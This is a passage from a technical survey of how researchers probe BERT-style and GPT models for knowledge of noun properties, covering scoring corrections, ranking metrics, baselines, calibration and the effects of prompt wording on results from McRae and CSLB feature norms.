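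Kauf and Ivanova tested the original method on short English sentences in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words. It gave longer sentences better scores on average, whereas GPT-2 gave them worse ones. With the correction, longer sentences scored worse, as they did with GPT-2. The correction also slightly improved results on BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs of sentences in which the model should prefer the grammatical one, from 84.8% to 85.0% for BERT-large and from 86.5% to 87.5% for RoBERTa-large. Hiding every piece of the word at once lowered the results to 82.6% and 85.9%, apparently because it penalizes split words too heavily.

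The correction brings a small gain on BLiMP, but it should matter more for noun properties, where the candidate words are often split into pieces. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge that a bias remains, because two gaps in a row indicate that the missing word has two pieces, so the piece "color" no longer competes with whole words like "red" or "round".

### Accuracy, recall and reciprocal rank

Three metrics can be used to score the model's ranked answers. Accuracy at $k$ is the share of nouns with at least one reference answer among the model's first $k$ answers. Recall at $k$ is the share of a noun's reference answers found among the first $k$, averaged over nouns. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of a correct answer, and its average is the mean reciprocal rank.

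These measures can give very different scores. Suppose the reference answers for "strawberry" are "red", "edible" and "sweet", and the model ranks them 2nd, 4th and 20th.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 1 | no reference answer in first place | 0 |
| Accuracy at 5 | at least one in the first five | 1 |
| Recall at 5 | two of three in the first five | 0.667 |
| Reciprocal rank, first correct answer only | 1/2 | 0.5 |
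| Reciprocal rank, averaged over all three | (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 | 0.267 |

Papers define mean reciprocal rank in two ways. Apidianaki and Garí Soler count only the first correct answer, in a related test where the model fills in "all", "most" or "some". Yang and colleagues average over all the reference answers. The same ranking can score 0.5 under the first definition and 0.267 under the second, so papers can seem to disagree about a model when they only calculate the score differently.

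Averaging over all the answers also keeps the maximum score below 1, because only one answer can come first. A perfect ranking of three reference answers scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61, and a perfect ranking of seven scores 0.37. A model that ranks answers equally well on both datasets will therefore score lower on CSLB, which has longer lists, than on McRae. Removing the other correct answers before computing each rank, as LAMA does, gives a perfect ranking a score of 1 however many reference answers there are. In the example, this moves "edible" up to 3rd and "sweet" up to 18th, and the score becomes 0.296.

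Accuracy at $k$ has the opposite bias and favors nouns with more reference answers. With 209 candidates, a random ranking has a 2.4% chance of placing a correct answer in the top five for a noun with one reference answer, and about 14% for a noun with six. Recall is fairer to nouns with few reference answers, but it also has a ceiling, since five answers can't cover all the properties of a noun that has nine.

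Definitions of recall also vary. Apidianaki and Garí Soler average it only over nouns with at least one correct answer in the first $k$, so "strawberry" drops out of the average at $k = 1$. The usual definition counts it as zero. Leaving out the zeros raises the average, so scores under the two definitions shouldn't be compared directly.

The number of nouns also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. With 509 nouns, an accuracy of about 25% has a 95% margin of error of almost four percentage points. Small differences between models should therefore be checked with a paired test, which compares the models noun by noun.

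### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a method that ignores the sentence would get. The simplest such method is a random ranking, and it's better to calculate its expected score than to simulate it. Expected recall at $k$ is $k$ divided by the number of candidates, so recall at 10 should be 4.8% for the McRae adjectives. Yang and colleagues report 1.4% in their main results, which is too low to be due to chance with this many pairs. When they split the same data by how widely the properties hold, random recall is between 3.8% and 5.0%, as expected.

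The second baseline uses GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other. It ranks adjectives by the cosine of the angle between each adjective's vector and the noun's. A high cosine shows that two words appear in similar contexts, not that one is true of the other. "Hot" and "cold" have similar vectors, so the cosine is a poor way to choose between them for "soup".

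The frequency baseline is the hardest of the three to beat. It ranks adjectives by how often they come directly before the noun in Google Ngrams, a large collection of word-sequence counts. "White ambulance" has a count of 687 and "red ambulance" 193, so "white" ranks higher. "Loud ambulance" has a count of zero, so "loud" ranks at the bottom even though people listed it as a property of ambulances. About 15% of the McRae pairs and 26% of the CSLB pairs don't appear in the counts. Even so, this baseline's mean reciprocal rank on the McRae nouns is 0.192, against 0.194 for BERT-large.

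Apidianaki and Garí Soler also use a frequency baseline, but theirs ranks every word found before the noun except stop words (very common words such as "the") and punctuation. A word like "weather" in "weather balloon" can take a place in the ranking that would go to an adjective in the candidate version. This makes their baseline weaker, but it's right for an open-vocabulary test, because a baseline should generally choose from the same words as the model.

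Another useful baseline gives the same answer for every noun. Always answering "small" is right for 24% of the McRae nouns, close to the 27% accuracy at 1 that BERT-large achieves in candidate ranking. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because choosing "small" requires looking at the norms. A fair version would pick the most common adjectives from a separate set of nouns.

### Correcting for words that fit any noun

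A model may rank "good" highly for strawberries only because "good" is common after "are". Dividing by the word's probability in a neutral sentence corrects for this. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, developed a version for multiple-choice questions. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, they compute

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

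where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short text that sets up the same kind of answer without the question. For "The bar closed because", it is just "because". The name stands for domain conditional pointwise mutual information.

The starting point for this score was competition between different wordings of the same answer. In one example, the question is what to use to submerge oneself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A language model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", which is equally good but isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than a wrong option with a more common wording. Dividing by $P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})$ compensates for this because a rare wording is also improbable without the question.

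For noun properties, the neutral sentence could be "most things are [MASK]". Suppose, with invented numbers again, that "good" has a probability of 6% for strawberries and 8% for things, while "red" has 3% for strawberries and 0.5% for things. Without the correction, "good" ranks above "red". With it, "red" scores 6 (3 / 0.5) and "good" scores 0.75 (6 / 8), because replacing "things" with "strawberries" makes "red" more probable and "good" less probable.

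Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3. It was the best method or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of them, depending on the size of the model. It raised the largest GPT-3's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered its score on the easy part of ARC, another such set, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many correct answers in the easy part of ARC are stock phrases, which are likely in any context.

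The ARC result suggests that the correction could hurt accuracy on noun properties, because common adjectives are often correct. It would lower the score of "small" even for the many McRae nouns that are small. It may also raise the scores of rare adjectives whose tiny probabilities are unreliable. Holtzman and colleagues didn't test masked models or feature norms, so it makes sense to try the correction on the nouns set aside for choosing the template and to report scores with and without it.

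Whole-sentence scoring already includes part of this correction. Take only the noun $n$ and the adjective $a$, and assume that the model's predictions are consistent with each other. Let $I$ be the log of how much more probable the adjective becomes once the noun is known, $\log P(a \mid n) - \log P(a)$. By Bayes' rule, the noun becomes more probable by the same factor once the adjective is known. The pseudo-log-likelihood adds both predictions:

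$$\log P(a \mid n) + \log P(n \mid a) = \log P(a) + \log P(n) + 2I$$

$P(n)$ is the same for every candidate, so scoring the whole sentence ranks candidates by $\log P(a) + 2I$. Scoring the gap alone ranks them by $\log P(a) + I$, and the full correction ranks them by $I$. Scoring the whole sentence therefore gives the link between noun and adjective twice as much weight as scoring the gap alone, so the adjective's frequency matters less. This is only an approximation, because real models aren't perfectly consistent and real sentences have more words.

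### Comparing masked and left-to-right models

Whole-sentence scores also let researchers give masked and left-to-right models the same test. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) provides such a test, built from 7,731 facts covering 60 relations. Each fact has one sentence per possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and the model is right if the true sentence scores highest. The score is the ordinary log-probability for left-to-right models and Kauf and Ivanova's corrected score for masked models. Answers can have any number of pieces.

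Wiland and colleagues found that adding the scores of all the tokens in a sentence gave significantly better accuracy than scoring only the answer's tokens. This fits with the full sum giving more weight to the link between subject and answer. Averaging the scores tended to do worse than adding them because, as with "colorful", the later tokens of a long word are easy to predict and raise its average.

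Random guessing scores 4.7% on BEAR. BERT-large scored 19.9% and RoBERTa-large 21.5%, slightly better than the 19.0% scored by GPT-2 medium, a left-to-right model of similar size. The best of the 22 models tested, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 66.9%.

BEAR's scoring method suits noun properties better than its data does. Each question in BEAR has one correct answer, and within a relation each answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Wiland and colleagues left out what objects are made of because Wikidata often lists only some of an object's materials. BEAR doesn't cover noun properties, which would raise the same problem of incomplete answer lists.

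Researchers can also use BEAR to test whether the scores indicate how likely an answer is to be right. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) converts the sentence scores into percentages with the softmax function and treats the highest as the model's confidence. In Wiland and colleagues' illustration, Kampala scores −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8, so the softmax gives Kampala 65% and Bandar Seri Begawan 26%. A model is well calibrated if answers with 65% confidence are right about 65% of the time.

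To measure calibration, Kissling and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into 20 groups of equal size and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, so 0 is perfect. They tested 21 left-to-right and 8 masked models, and most were overconfident, especially the masked ones. The table shows some models with similar accuracy.

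| Model | Type | Accuracy | Error, one template | Error, five templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | masked | 19.3% | 0.452 | 0.198 |
| OPT-350M | left-to-right | 19.0% | 0.265 | 0.098 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.144 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | 22.0% | 0.400 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | left-to-right | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.083 |

With one template, BERT-large's confidence was off by about 45 percentage points on average. Kissling and colleagues attribute the masked models' larger errors mainly to the pseudo-log-likelihood, which isn't a real sentence probability. The double weight on the link between the words probably contributes, because it widens the gaps between the candidates' scores, which the softmax turns into higher confidence. A score can therefore rank the answers well and still make the model overconfident.

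The last column uses five templates, each wording the statement differently. The program adds up the confidence from the templates that gave the chosen answer, then divides by five, so every template that gave a different answer lowers the result. This was the best method for most models, and it more than halved the error for all five models in the table. Small models were far too confident when they had few candidate answers to choose from, and the error levelled off only at around 15 to 20 candidates.

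These percentages need even more caution for noun properties, because several correct answers have to share the 100%. Kissling and colleagues note that questions with several correct answers would need a measure that checks the model's confidence in every option. Until such a measure exists for feature norms, a masked model's scores are better used to rank adjectives than to set a threshold above which the model counts as having learned a property.

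## What BERT-style models answer when asked for noun properties

Apidianaki and Garí Soler ran the open-vocabulary test on all 509 McRae nouns with each of their templates. BERT-large did best with "most NOUNS are [MASK]". For 287 nouns (56.4%), its ten most probable words included at least one reference adjective. The smaller BERT-base did best with "NOUNS are usually [MASK]" and succeeded on 222 nouns (43.6%). BERT-large's first word was right far less often, matching the norms for only 15 of the 90 nouns that the two linguists also checked by hand.

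The 56.4% figure slightly overstates performance because it is the best of 11 results on the same nouns. With two of the weaker templates, BERT-large found a correct adjective for fewer nouns than the frequency baseline did. The answers for balloons and mittens, which come from other templates, show what failures can look like.

| Prompt | BERT's answers | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| all balloons are [MASK] | empty, free, flown, filled, lit, inflated, green, destroyed, closed, used | colourful, large, round |
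| mittens are generally [MASK] | white, black, red, yellow, flat, thick, short, thin | knitted, colourful |

None of these answers matches the norms. The balloon answers are mostly about what people do to balloons, such as filling, flying and destroying them. The mittens answers are closer to a description, and Apidianaki and Garí Soler count these answers as evidence that BERT encodes some knowledge the norms leave out.

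### Ranking only the adjectives from the norms

Yang and colleagues tested the same 509 nouns with candidate ranking, and added nouns from CSLB. They used the 50 nouns they had set aside to choose the templates, picking "most NOUNS are [MASK]" for BERT-large and GPT-2 and "a NOUN is generally [MASK]" for RoBERTa-large. The table gives accuracy and recall in percent. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages over all the reference answers.

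| | McRae: accuracy at 1 | at 5 | Recall at 10 | MRR | CSLB: accuracy at 1 | at 5 | Recall at 10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 16.3 | 42.2 | 26.6 | 0.124 | 18.5 | 46.6 | 16.4 | 0.078 |
| Frequency baseline | 23.4 | 65.2 | 47.7 | 0.192 | 27.9 | 72.1 | 30.3 | 0.122 |
| BERT-large | 27.3 | 60.3 | 43.6 | 0.194 | 31.4 | 72.1 | 29.2 | 0.123 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24.6 | 63.1 | 46.3 | 0.188 | 34.1 | 79.1 | 34.8 | 0.138 |
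| GPT-2 large | 22.0 | 60.7 | 42.9 | 0.173 | 35.6 | 77.0 | 32.4 | 0.136 |
| GPT-3 | 37.9 | 61.5 | 44.2 | – | 47.0 | 72.2 | 29.7 | – |

On the McRae nouns, BERT-large, which was trained on 3.3 billion words, does no better overall than a frequency baseline that counts how often each adjective comes right before the noun. BERT-large beats the baseline on first answers, loses to it on the first five, and ties on mean reciprocal rank. Both differences are small, at about 20 nouns for first answers and about 25 for the first five. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance alone could produce gaps of five or six points, though a paired test might be more sensitive.

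The other models do better against the baseline on CSLB. RoBERTa-large gives a correct adjective among its first five answers for 79.1% of nouns, seven points more than the baseline, and GPT-2 leads the baseline by almost eight points on first answers. Those gaps are too large to put down to chance. Part of the reason may be that the baseline is weaker here, since more of the CSLB pairs never occur in the counts. However, BERT-large was compared with the same baseline and again only tied with it on most measures.

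BERT-large and the baseline tie on the McRae nouns because each scores higher on one of two groups of pairs. Yang and colleagues scored the prototypical pairs (such as "red strawberry") separately from the rest. On the 785 prototypical pairs, BERT-large has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.191 and the baseline 0.142. On the other 807 pairs, BERT-large has 0.197 and the baseline 0.240. Writers often put an adjective before a noun to pick out some of the things it names, as in "electric guitar", so the baseline's counts favour properties that only some guitars have. BERT-large does about equally well on both groups, so it can't simply be reproducing the counts, even though its overall score is the same.

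Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 109 nouns that each have one typical colour, with 11 colours to choose from. BERT-large, GPT-2 and the frequency baseline all ranked the right colour first for 44.0% of the nouns, RoBERTa-large for 48.6%, and GPT-3 for 74.3%.

GPT-3 was also much better than the other models at giving a correct first adjective, but over five answers it fell behind RoBERTa-large and the frequency baseline on the McRae nouns. It had to write its own adjectives instead of choosing from the norms, which should have made the task harder. But it was asked directly for the noun's properties, which is close to the task given to the people who produced the norms and much clearer than "most strawberries are". GPT-3 has no mean reciprocal rank because it didn't rank every adjective.

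BERT-large's 60.3% isn't directly comparable with the 56.4% from 2021, because the first figure is for the top five of 209 adjectives and the second is for the top ten of the whole vocabulary. The studies' leads over their baselines aren't comparable either, because the two baselines ranked different sets of words. Comparing only first answers is rougher but fairer. With the same template, 15 of 90 (17%) were correct in the open vocabulary, against 27.3% with candidate ranking. Even allowing for the small sample, most of that difference probably comes from excluding words outside the candidate list.

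### The same adjectives for unrelated nouns

Yang and colleagues found that text-only models consistently repeated lists of adjectives for different nouns, while models with access to images varied more. RoBERTa-large's first five adjectives for both "mittens" and "penguin" were "male", "healthy", "white", "black" and "small", in that order. Owls and flamingos also shared a list: "male", "black", "white", "brown" and "healthy".

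Looking only for identical lists understates the problem. Yang and colleagues print RoBERTa-large's first five adjectives for a random sample of 12 nouns, including "wand", "raven", "limousine", "violin" and "donkey". "White" is in every list except the one for "toilet".

"Black" and "white" are good answers for a penguin, so a test that requires only one correct adjective in five would probably count the penguin as a success. But the list for mittens is identical, which suggests that the noun had little effect on the answers.

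GPT-3 repeated itself for a different reason. It gave "tart, acidic, sweet, juicy, smooth" for 20 nouns, mostly fruits but also "cap", "cape" and "pine". These five adjectives come first in the prompt's kiwi example, in the same order, so GPT-3 evidently copied them. Some are true of a lemon, but GPT-3 could copy them knowing only that lemons resemble kiwis. Testing it with a different example, or with several from different categories, would show how much of its score depends on copying.

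For the masked models, the most likely explanation is that the template itself favours certain words. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found this with encyclopaedic facts in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. They built a new set of facts for the 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA, in which each answer to a relation was correct equally often. In an average relation, the five most common correct answers covered only 7.8% of the facts, but BERT-large's five most common predictions covered 52.2%. BERT-large kept giving the answers it had given on LAMA, and its precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set.

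Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, so that "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]" became "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT-large's answers still correlated above 0.6 with the distribution it produced when the prompts included the subjects. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", meaning that the prompt determines which answers are likely and the subject moves the prediction only moderately.

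They didn't test noun properties, but the repeated adjectives fit the same pattern. The prompt "A NOUN is generally" would favour "white" and "small" before the model takes the noun into account, and a noun with little influence on the prediction would leave that order mostly unchanged. The same test would be easy to run here by hiding the noun and checking how much of the ranking stays the same.

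### From properties to the noun

Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, turned the question round and asked the model for the noun. They took nouns and properties from the CSLB norms, masked the noun, and added clues one at a time, starting with the property that most people had listed. RoBERTa-large's first three answers for "bear" changed like this:

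| Prompt | First three answers |
|---|---|
| A [MASK] has fur. | dog, cat, fox |
| A [MASK] has fur, is big, and has claws. | cat, bear, lion |
| The same clues, plus five more: it has teeth, eats, is brown, lives in woods and is an animal. | bear, wolf, cat |

The full test had 2,660 prompts, ten for each of 266 nouns, with the number of clues going from one to ten. The models ranked a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 words. With one clue, RoBERTa-large had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23. Scores for all four models (the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa) rose steeply with more clues and began to level off after four or five. With ten clues, they ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. RoBERTa-large was the best by a wide margin, scoring higher with four clues than any other model did with ten.

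A mean reciprocal rank above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the model's first answer is right for most nouns, although Weir and colleagues interpret it that way. A model that always ranked the right noun second would already score 0.5. A score of 0.85 does guarantee it, because the model must then rank at least 70% of the nouns first.

The choice of clues also matters. The properties that the most people had listed helped more than a random selection, and those that the fewest had listed helped less. Clues about how a thing looks ("has fur") were less useful than clues about what it does or where it is found. Weir and colleagues offer two explanations. Models trained only on text may learn less about appearance, or such clues may be less specific, since the average perceptual property in the norms belongs to about six nouns and the average non-perceptual one to about three. The experiment can't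 separate these explanations, but comparing clues that fit the same number of nouns would.

Many of the errors are reasonable. For example, "cow" ranks above "buffalo", but the ten clues for "buffalo" ("has horns", "eats grass", "lives in herds" and so on) don't rule out a cow. More clues don't always help. After five clues about a tiger, RoBERTa-large gave "tiger" a probability of about 61%. After ten, which included "is a cat" and "is a big cat", it gave "cat" 74% and "tiger" 20%.

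Weir and colleagues use the helicopter in their conclusion to illustrate how a model can infer a thing from its description, but the results for it were mixed. BERT-large ranked "helicopter" first after five clues. RoBERTa-large, the strongest model in the study, ranked "plane" above it after both five and ten clues, even with rotors and blades in the prompt.

Newer models are very good at a related task. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word, in this case "moon". LLaMA3-70B, a left-to-right model, produced exactly the right word for 79.5% of definitions after seeing one worked example, and for 89.5% after 24. Among the 66 other models tested, larger ones generally did better. A definition is easier to work with than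 a list of properties because it is written to single out one thing, so these figures don't show how much better LLaMA3-70B would be at the bear test.

### From the noun to its properties

Weir and colleagues also ran the test from noun to property, with prompts like "Everyone knows that a bear has [MASK]". They used the opening phrase to steer the model towards common knowledge, because a masked model can't be asked directly for the properties of a bear. The prompts covered the relations "is", "is a", "has", "has a" and "made of", and the researchers counted only single-word answers.

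Their measure, mean average precision, allows for several correct answers. If a noun has $R$ reference answers and the $i$-th one that the model reaches is at rank $r_i$, the average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

If the three answers for "strawberry" rank 2nd, 4th and 20th, the average precision is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/20) / 3, or 0.383. A perfect ranking scores 1 however many answers there are. With only one answer, average precision equals reciprocal rank.

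In the table, "restricted" means the model ranked only words that people had used with that relation for any noun. The last column is the rank correlation between RoBERTa-large's probabilities for the correct answers and how many people gave each answer.

| Relation | Prompts | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large, restricted | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 583 | 0.080 | 0.190 | 0.212 | 0.113 |
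| is a | 506 | 0.318 | 0.462 | 0.559 | 0.386 |
| has | 564 | 0.043 | 0.317 | 0.367 | 0.316 |
| has a | 537 | 0.260 | 0.263 | 0.329 | 0.209 |
| made of | 495 | 0.328 | 0.503 | 0.533 | 0.339 |

Both models score far lower on the "is" relation, which covers adjectives, than on "is a" and "made of". One reason is that many kinds of word can follow "is". For "Everyone knows that a hamster is", people had listed "small", "alive", "cute", "white" and "black". BERT-large answered "dead", "real", "dangerous" and "involved". RoBERTa-large did much better with "cute", "adorable", "harmless" and "alive", though only "cute" and "alive" count as correct under a strict comparison with people's answers. "Has" is also ambiguous because a verb can follow it, and BERT-large's answers for a motorcycle included "crashed", "arrived" and "died".

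Grammar explains only part of the low score for "is". Restricting the vocabulary removes "involved" and most similar words, but raises RoBERTa-large's score only from 0.190 to 0.212. The score is therefore low mostly because the model predicts properties that the norms don't list for the noun. Some of these will be true of the noun, but the restricted score is low enough to suggest that the model also makes real errors.

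BERT-large scored high on "made of" (0.328), even though both BERT models answered "wood" for nearly every noun. Things are made of relatively few materials, so a model can do fairly well by repeating the common ones. Without a baseline that gives the same list of materials every time, it's hard to know how much of the score depends on the noun. The models also repeated answers for the other relations. All except RoBERTa-large often answered that things are "dangerous", and RoBERTa-base often answered that they have "legs".

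### Why the noun is easier to find

The bear appears in both experiments. People listed "fur" more than any other property, with 27 of the 30 giving it. "Fur" helps RoBERTa-large predict "bear" when it is given as a clue, but it isn't among the model's first five answers to "a bear has", which are "teeth", "claws", "eyes", "ears" and "horns".

Most of the difference comes from how much information the prompt contains. Ten clues identify a bear much better than the word "bear" identifies the one property a researcher has in mind. The advantage disappears with a single clue. RoBERTa-large then scores 0.23, which is close to its 0.190 for "is" and well below its scores for "is a" and "made of". The nouns and clues differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that predicting a noun from a property isn't easier in itself than predicting a property from a noun.

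Combining clues also narrows down the possible nouns. Many animals have fur and many things are brown, but few furry brown things are big and live in woods. Devereux and colleagues counted an average of 14.4 features per CSLB noun, of which 3.4 belonged to only one or two nouns. A list of ten clues will often include at least one of these rare features, so a model can find the noun without having learned the other nine properties very well. By contrast, an adjective like "small" fits over a hundred of the McRae nouns, and the prompt "most blueberries are" doesn't indicate that the researcher wants size rather than taste.

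The test design helps too. "A [MASK] has fur" accepts little except a singular noun, so adjectives and participles hardly compete. Some of the clues name the category, such as "is an animal" or "is a car" (for a taxi). Weir and colleagues also dropped nouns outside the shared vocabulary, which removes the rarer ones that a tokenizer would split, and nouns beginning with a vowel sound, because the "A" before the gap would have counted against them. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave only 266 of the 638 CSLB nouns, probably the easier ones. Finally, a prompt for the noun has one correct answer that the researcher knows in advance, whereas the norms used to score properties leave out many true ones.

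### "Marginal knowledge" or "captured"?

Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that BERT has "marginal knowledge" of noun properties. Weir and colleagues conclude that models like BERT and RoBERTa have captured what people tacitly assume about things, and call the models "profoundly effective" at finding a noun from its properties. These conclusions are closer than they sound. Both studies asked BERT-large for adjectives, and Weir and colleagues report an average precision of 0.080 on that task, which is also marginal. Their stronger conclusion rests mainly on finding nouns from properties and on the results for RoBERTa-large.

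Apidianaki and Garí Soler fairly describe BERT-large's ability to reproduce the norms as "marginal". The word is probably too harsh for what the model has learned, since the two linguists accepted far more of its answers than the norms contain, and its lead over word counts on prototypical properties is hard to explain unless it has learned something about the nouns. "Marginal" may also not apply to RoBERTa-large, which clearly beat the frequency baseline on the CSLB nouns.

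The word "captured" is justified for the link between a noun and a whole set of its properties. RoBERTa-large ranked the right noun first, out of 21,000 words, for at least 70% of the descriptions, so it must have learned a good deal about which properties go together. But the word is too strong for single properties. A model that needs several clues to reach "bear", and then leaves fur out of its first five answers about bears, has learned an association that is not easy to retrieve.

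*COMPS* tests between these two by giving the model a pair of sentences that attribute the same property to different nouns, such as "a robin can fly" and "a penguin can fly", and checking whether it rates the true one as more likely. Because the property is the same in both sentences, a general bias toward words like "white" or "dangerous" can't decide the result. The test also doesn't require the model to produce the particular property, out of a robin's many, that the researcher had in mind.

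## How the wording of the prompt changes the result

BERT often completes "a balloon is [MASK]", "balloons can be [MASK]" and "most balloons are [MASK]" with different words, although someone who knows about balloons could use the same word in all three. The choice of template can change the score as much as the choice of model.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler wrote eleven templates. Eight of them form four singular-plural pairs, which use "is", "is usually", "is generally" and "can be". One pair is "a balloon is usually [MASK]" and "balloons are usually [MASK]". The other three templates put "most", "all" or "some" before the plural. Yang and colleagues used candidate ranking to test all eleven on the 50 CSLB nouns they had set aside. The table gives recall at 10 in percent, with mean reciprocal rank in brackets.

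| Template | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| a NOUN is | 17.3 (0.067) | 23.6 (0.092) | 27.5 (0.097) |
| NOUNS are | 21.9 (0.070) | 21.1 (0.085) | 23.7 (0.098) |
| a NOUN is usually | 24.5 (0.082) | 26.5 (0.098) | 25.3 (0.107) |
| NOUNS are usually | 27.6 (0.107) | 23.7 (0.106) | 24.6 (0.113) |
| a NOUN is generally | 23.6 (0.087) | 27.9 (0.119) | 29.2 (0.114) |
| NOUNS are generally | 26.7 (0.097) | 25.3 (0.105) | 26.7 (0.128) |
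| a NOUN can be | 23.9 (0.102) | 22.7 (0.090) | 24.7 (0.105) |
| NOUNS can be | 26.4 (0.107) | 17.7 (0.073) | 18.3 (0.096) |
| most NOUNS are | 27.3 (0.107) | 25.7 (0.098) | 33.4 (0.122) |
| all NOUNS are | 20.5 (0.083) | 13.5 (0.073) | 31.3 (0.113) |
| some NOUNS are | 21.5 (0.082) | 23.5 (0.100) | 31.5 (0.097) |

Switching from a model's worst template to its best raises recall by 10 points for BERT-large, 14 for RoBERTa-large and 15 for GPT-2. On the remaining CSLB nouns, where each model used the template chosen for it, the three models were less than six points apart.

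The template also affects which model scores higher. RoBERTa-large beats BERT-large by six points with "a NOUN is" but loses by almost nine with "NOUNS can be". Adding "all" to "NOUNS are" raises GPT-2's recall by 7.6 points and lowers RoBERTa-large's by the same amount.

### How much 50 nouns can settle

BERT-large has its highest recall at 10 with the template "NOUNS are usually", 0.3 points ahead of "most NOUNS are". That lead could come from a single adjective, because CSLB nouns have 6.6 adjectives on average, and finding one more for one of the 50 nouns raises average recall by about 0.3 points. These two templates and "NOUNS can be" tie on mean reciprocal rank at 0.107.

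If the adjectives succeed or fail independently, a recall of 27% on 50 nouns has a 95% margin of error of roughly five points. The true margin is probably larger, because some nouns are harder than others. Comparing two templates on the same nouns removes part of that variation, but requires results for each noun, not just averages. So 50 nouns are probably enough to reject "a NOUN is" for BERT-large, which trails by ten points, but they can't distinguish the four templates that score between 26.4% and 27.6%.

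Better support for "most NOUNS are" comes from outside the table. It was also BERT-large's best template when Apidianaki and Garí Soler tested 509 McRae nouns, none of which are among the 50 development nouns. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies scored the answers differently. There is no such second test for RoBERTa-large or GPT-2.

The choice of template also depends on the selection rule. Yang and colleagues state in their main text that they chose the template with the highest mean reciprocal rank, but the caption of their results table gives the average over all metrics as the criterion. For GPT-2, the two rules lead to different templates. "NOUNS are generally" has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.128 against 0.122), but "most NOUNS are", the template they used, has the better average.

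### Why small changes have large effects

Apidianaki and Garí Soler found that BERT did better with plural templates than with singular ones, and suggest that plurals are more natural. In Google Ngrams, "apples are red" occurs 919 times and "an apple is red" 278 times. One pair of phrases is weak evidence, and the explanation doesn't fit the other models well. BERT-large has higher recall with the plural in all four singular-plural pairs in the table, but RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 have higher recall with the singular in all four. How natural a phrase is in English doesn't depend on the model, so at least part of the difference must come from how the models were built or what they learned from. Counting the templates in each model's own training text would test the explanation more directly than counting them in Google Ngrams.

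"Usually" and "generally" probably help because they mark the sentence as a general statement. Without one of them, "A balloon is" could begin a sentence about one particular balloon, which might be empty or lost. Either adverb raises recall for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in both singular and plural prompts, but "usually" slightly lowers it for GPT-2 in singular prompts.

Models tend to fill the blank after "can be" with past participles such as "inflated". In the open-vocabulary test, these participles compete with the adjectives, and BERT-large did worse than the frequency baseline with two templates, "a NOUN can be" and "a NOUN is usually". Candidate ranking removes participles that aren't in the norms, and "NOUNS can be" is among BERT-large's best templates under that method. A researcher should therefore choose the template using the same scoring method as the final test.

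"Has" can also lead a model to answer with a participle, and sometimes the noun itself is ambiguous. For "Everyone knows that an anchor has", the people who wrote the norms had listed "chain", "cable", "rope" and "point", while RoBERTa-large answered "job", "personality", "voice" and "story". These answers are reasonable for a television anchor, but they count as errors because the norms describe a ship's anchor.

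### The effect of "Everyone knows that"

Weir and colleagues tested the effect of their opening phrase by removing it. The table gives the average precision of the four BERT and RoBERTa models with the phrase, and the change in precision without it.

| Relation | With "Everyone knows that" | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.107 | −0.05 |
| has | 0.152 | −0.10 |
| is a | 0.325 | +0.06 |
| has a | 0.215 | +0.01 |

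Removing the phrase cuts the already low score for adjectives by nearly half. On "has", most of the average loss comes from RoBERTa-large, whose score drops by almost 0.3 from 0.317. Anyone who had tested it only with prompts like "a bear has [MASK]" would have concluded that it encoded almost no information about the parts of animals.

The phrase presumably helps with "is" and "has" because it makes the sentence less likely to be about one particular bear. "A bear is a" already reads like the start of a definition, so an unusual opening may only make the prompt less familiar. Weir and colleagues didn't test these explanations. They conclude that it is hard to write a prompt that gets the same type of answer from every model.

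### When "a" or "an" gives the answer away

An article directly before the gap indicates whether the missing word begins with a vowel sound. In an example from Weir and colleagues, models prefer "bee" in "A [MASK] buzzes" and "insect" in "An [MASK] buzzes". Always using "a" biases the model against answers that begin with a vowel sound. Matching the article to the right answer gives the model a clue that has nothing to do with the noun.

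The template "a [MASK] strawberry" would favour "red" over "edible", because "a" is used before consonant sounds. The plural, "[MASK] strawberries", avoids this problem. None of the eleven adjective templates has it, because a verb or adverb always comes before the gap.

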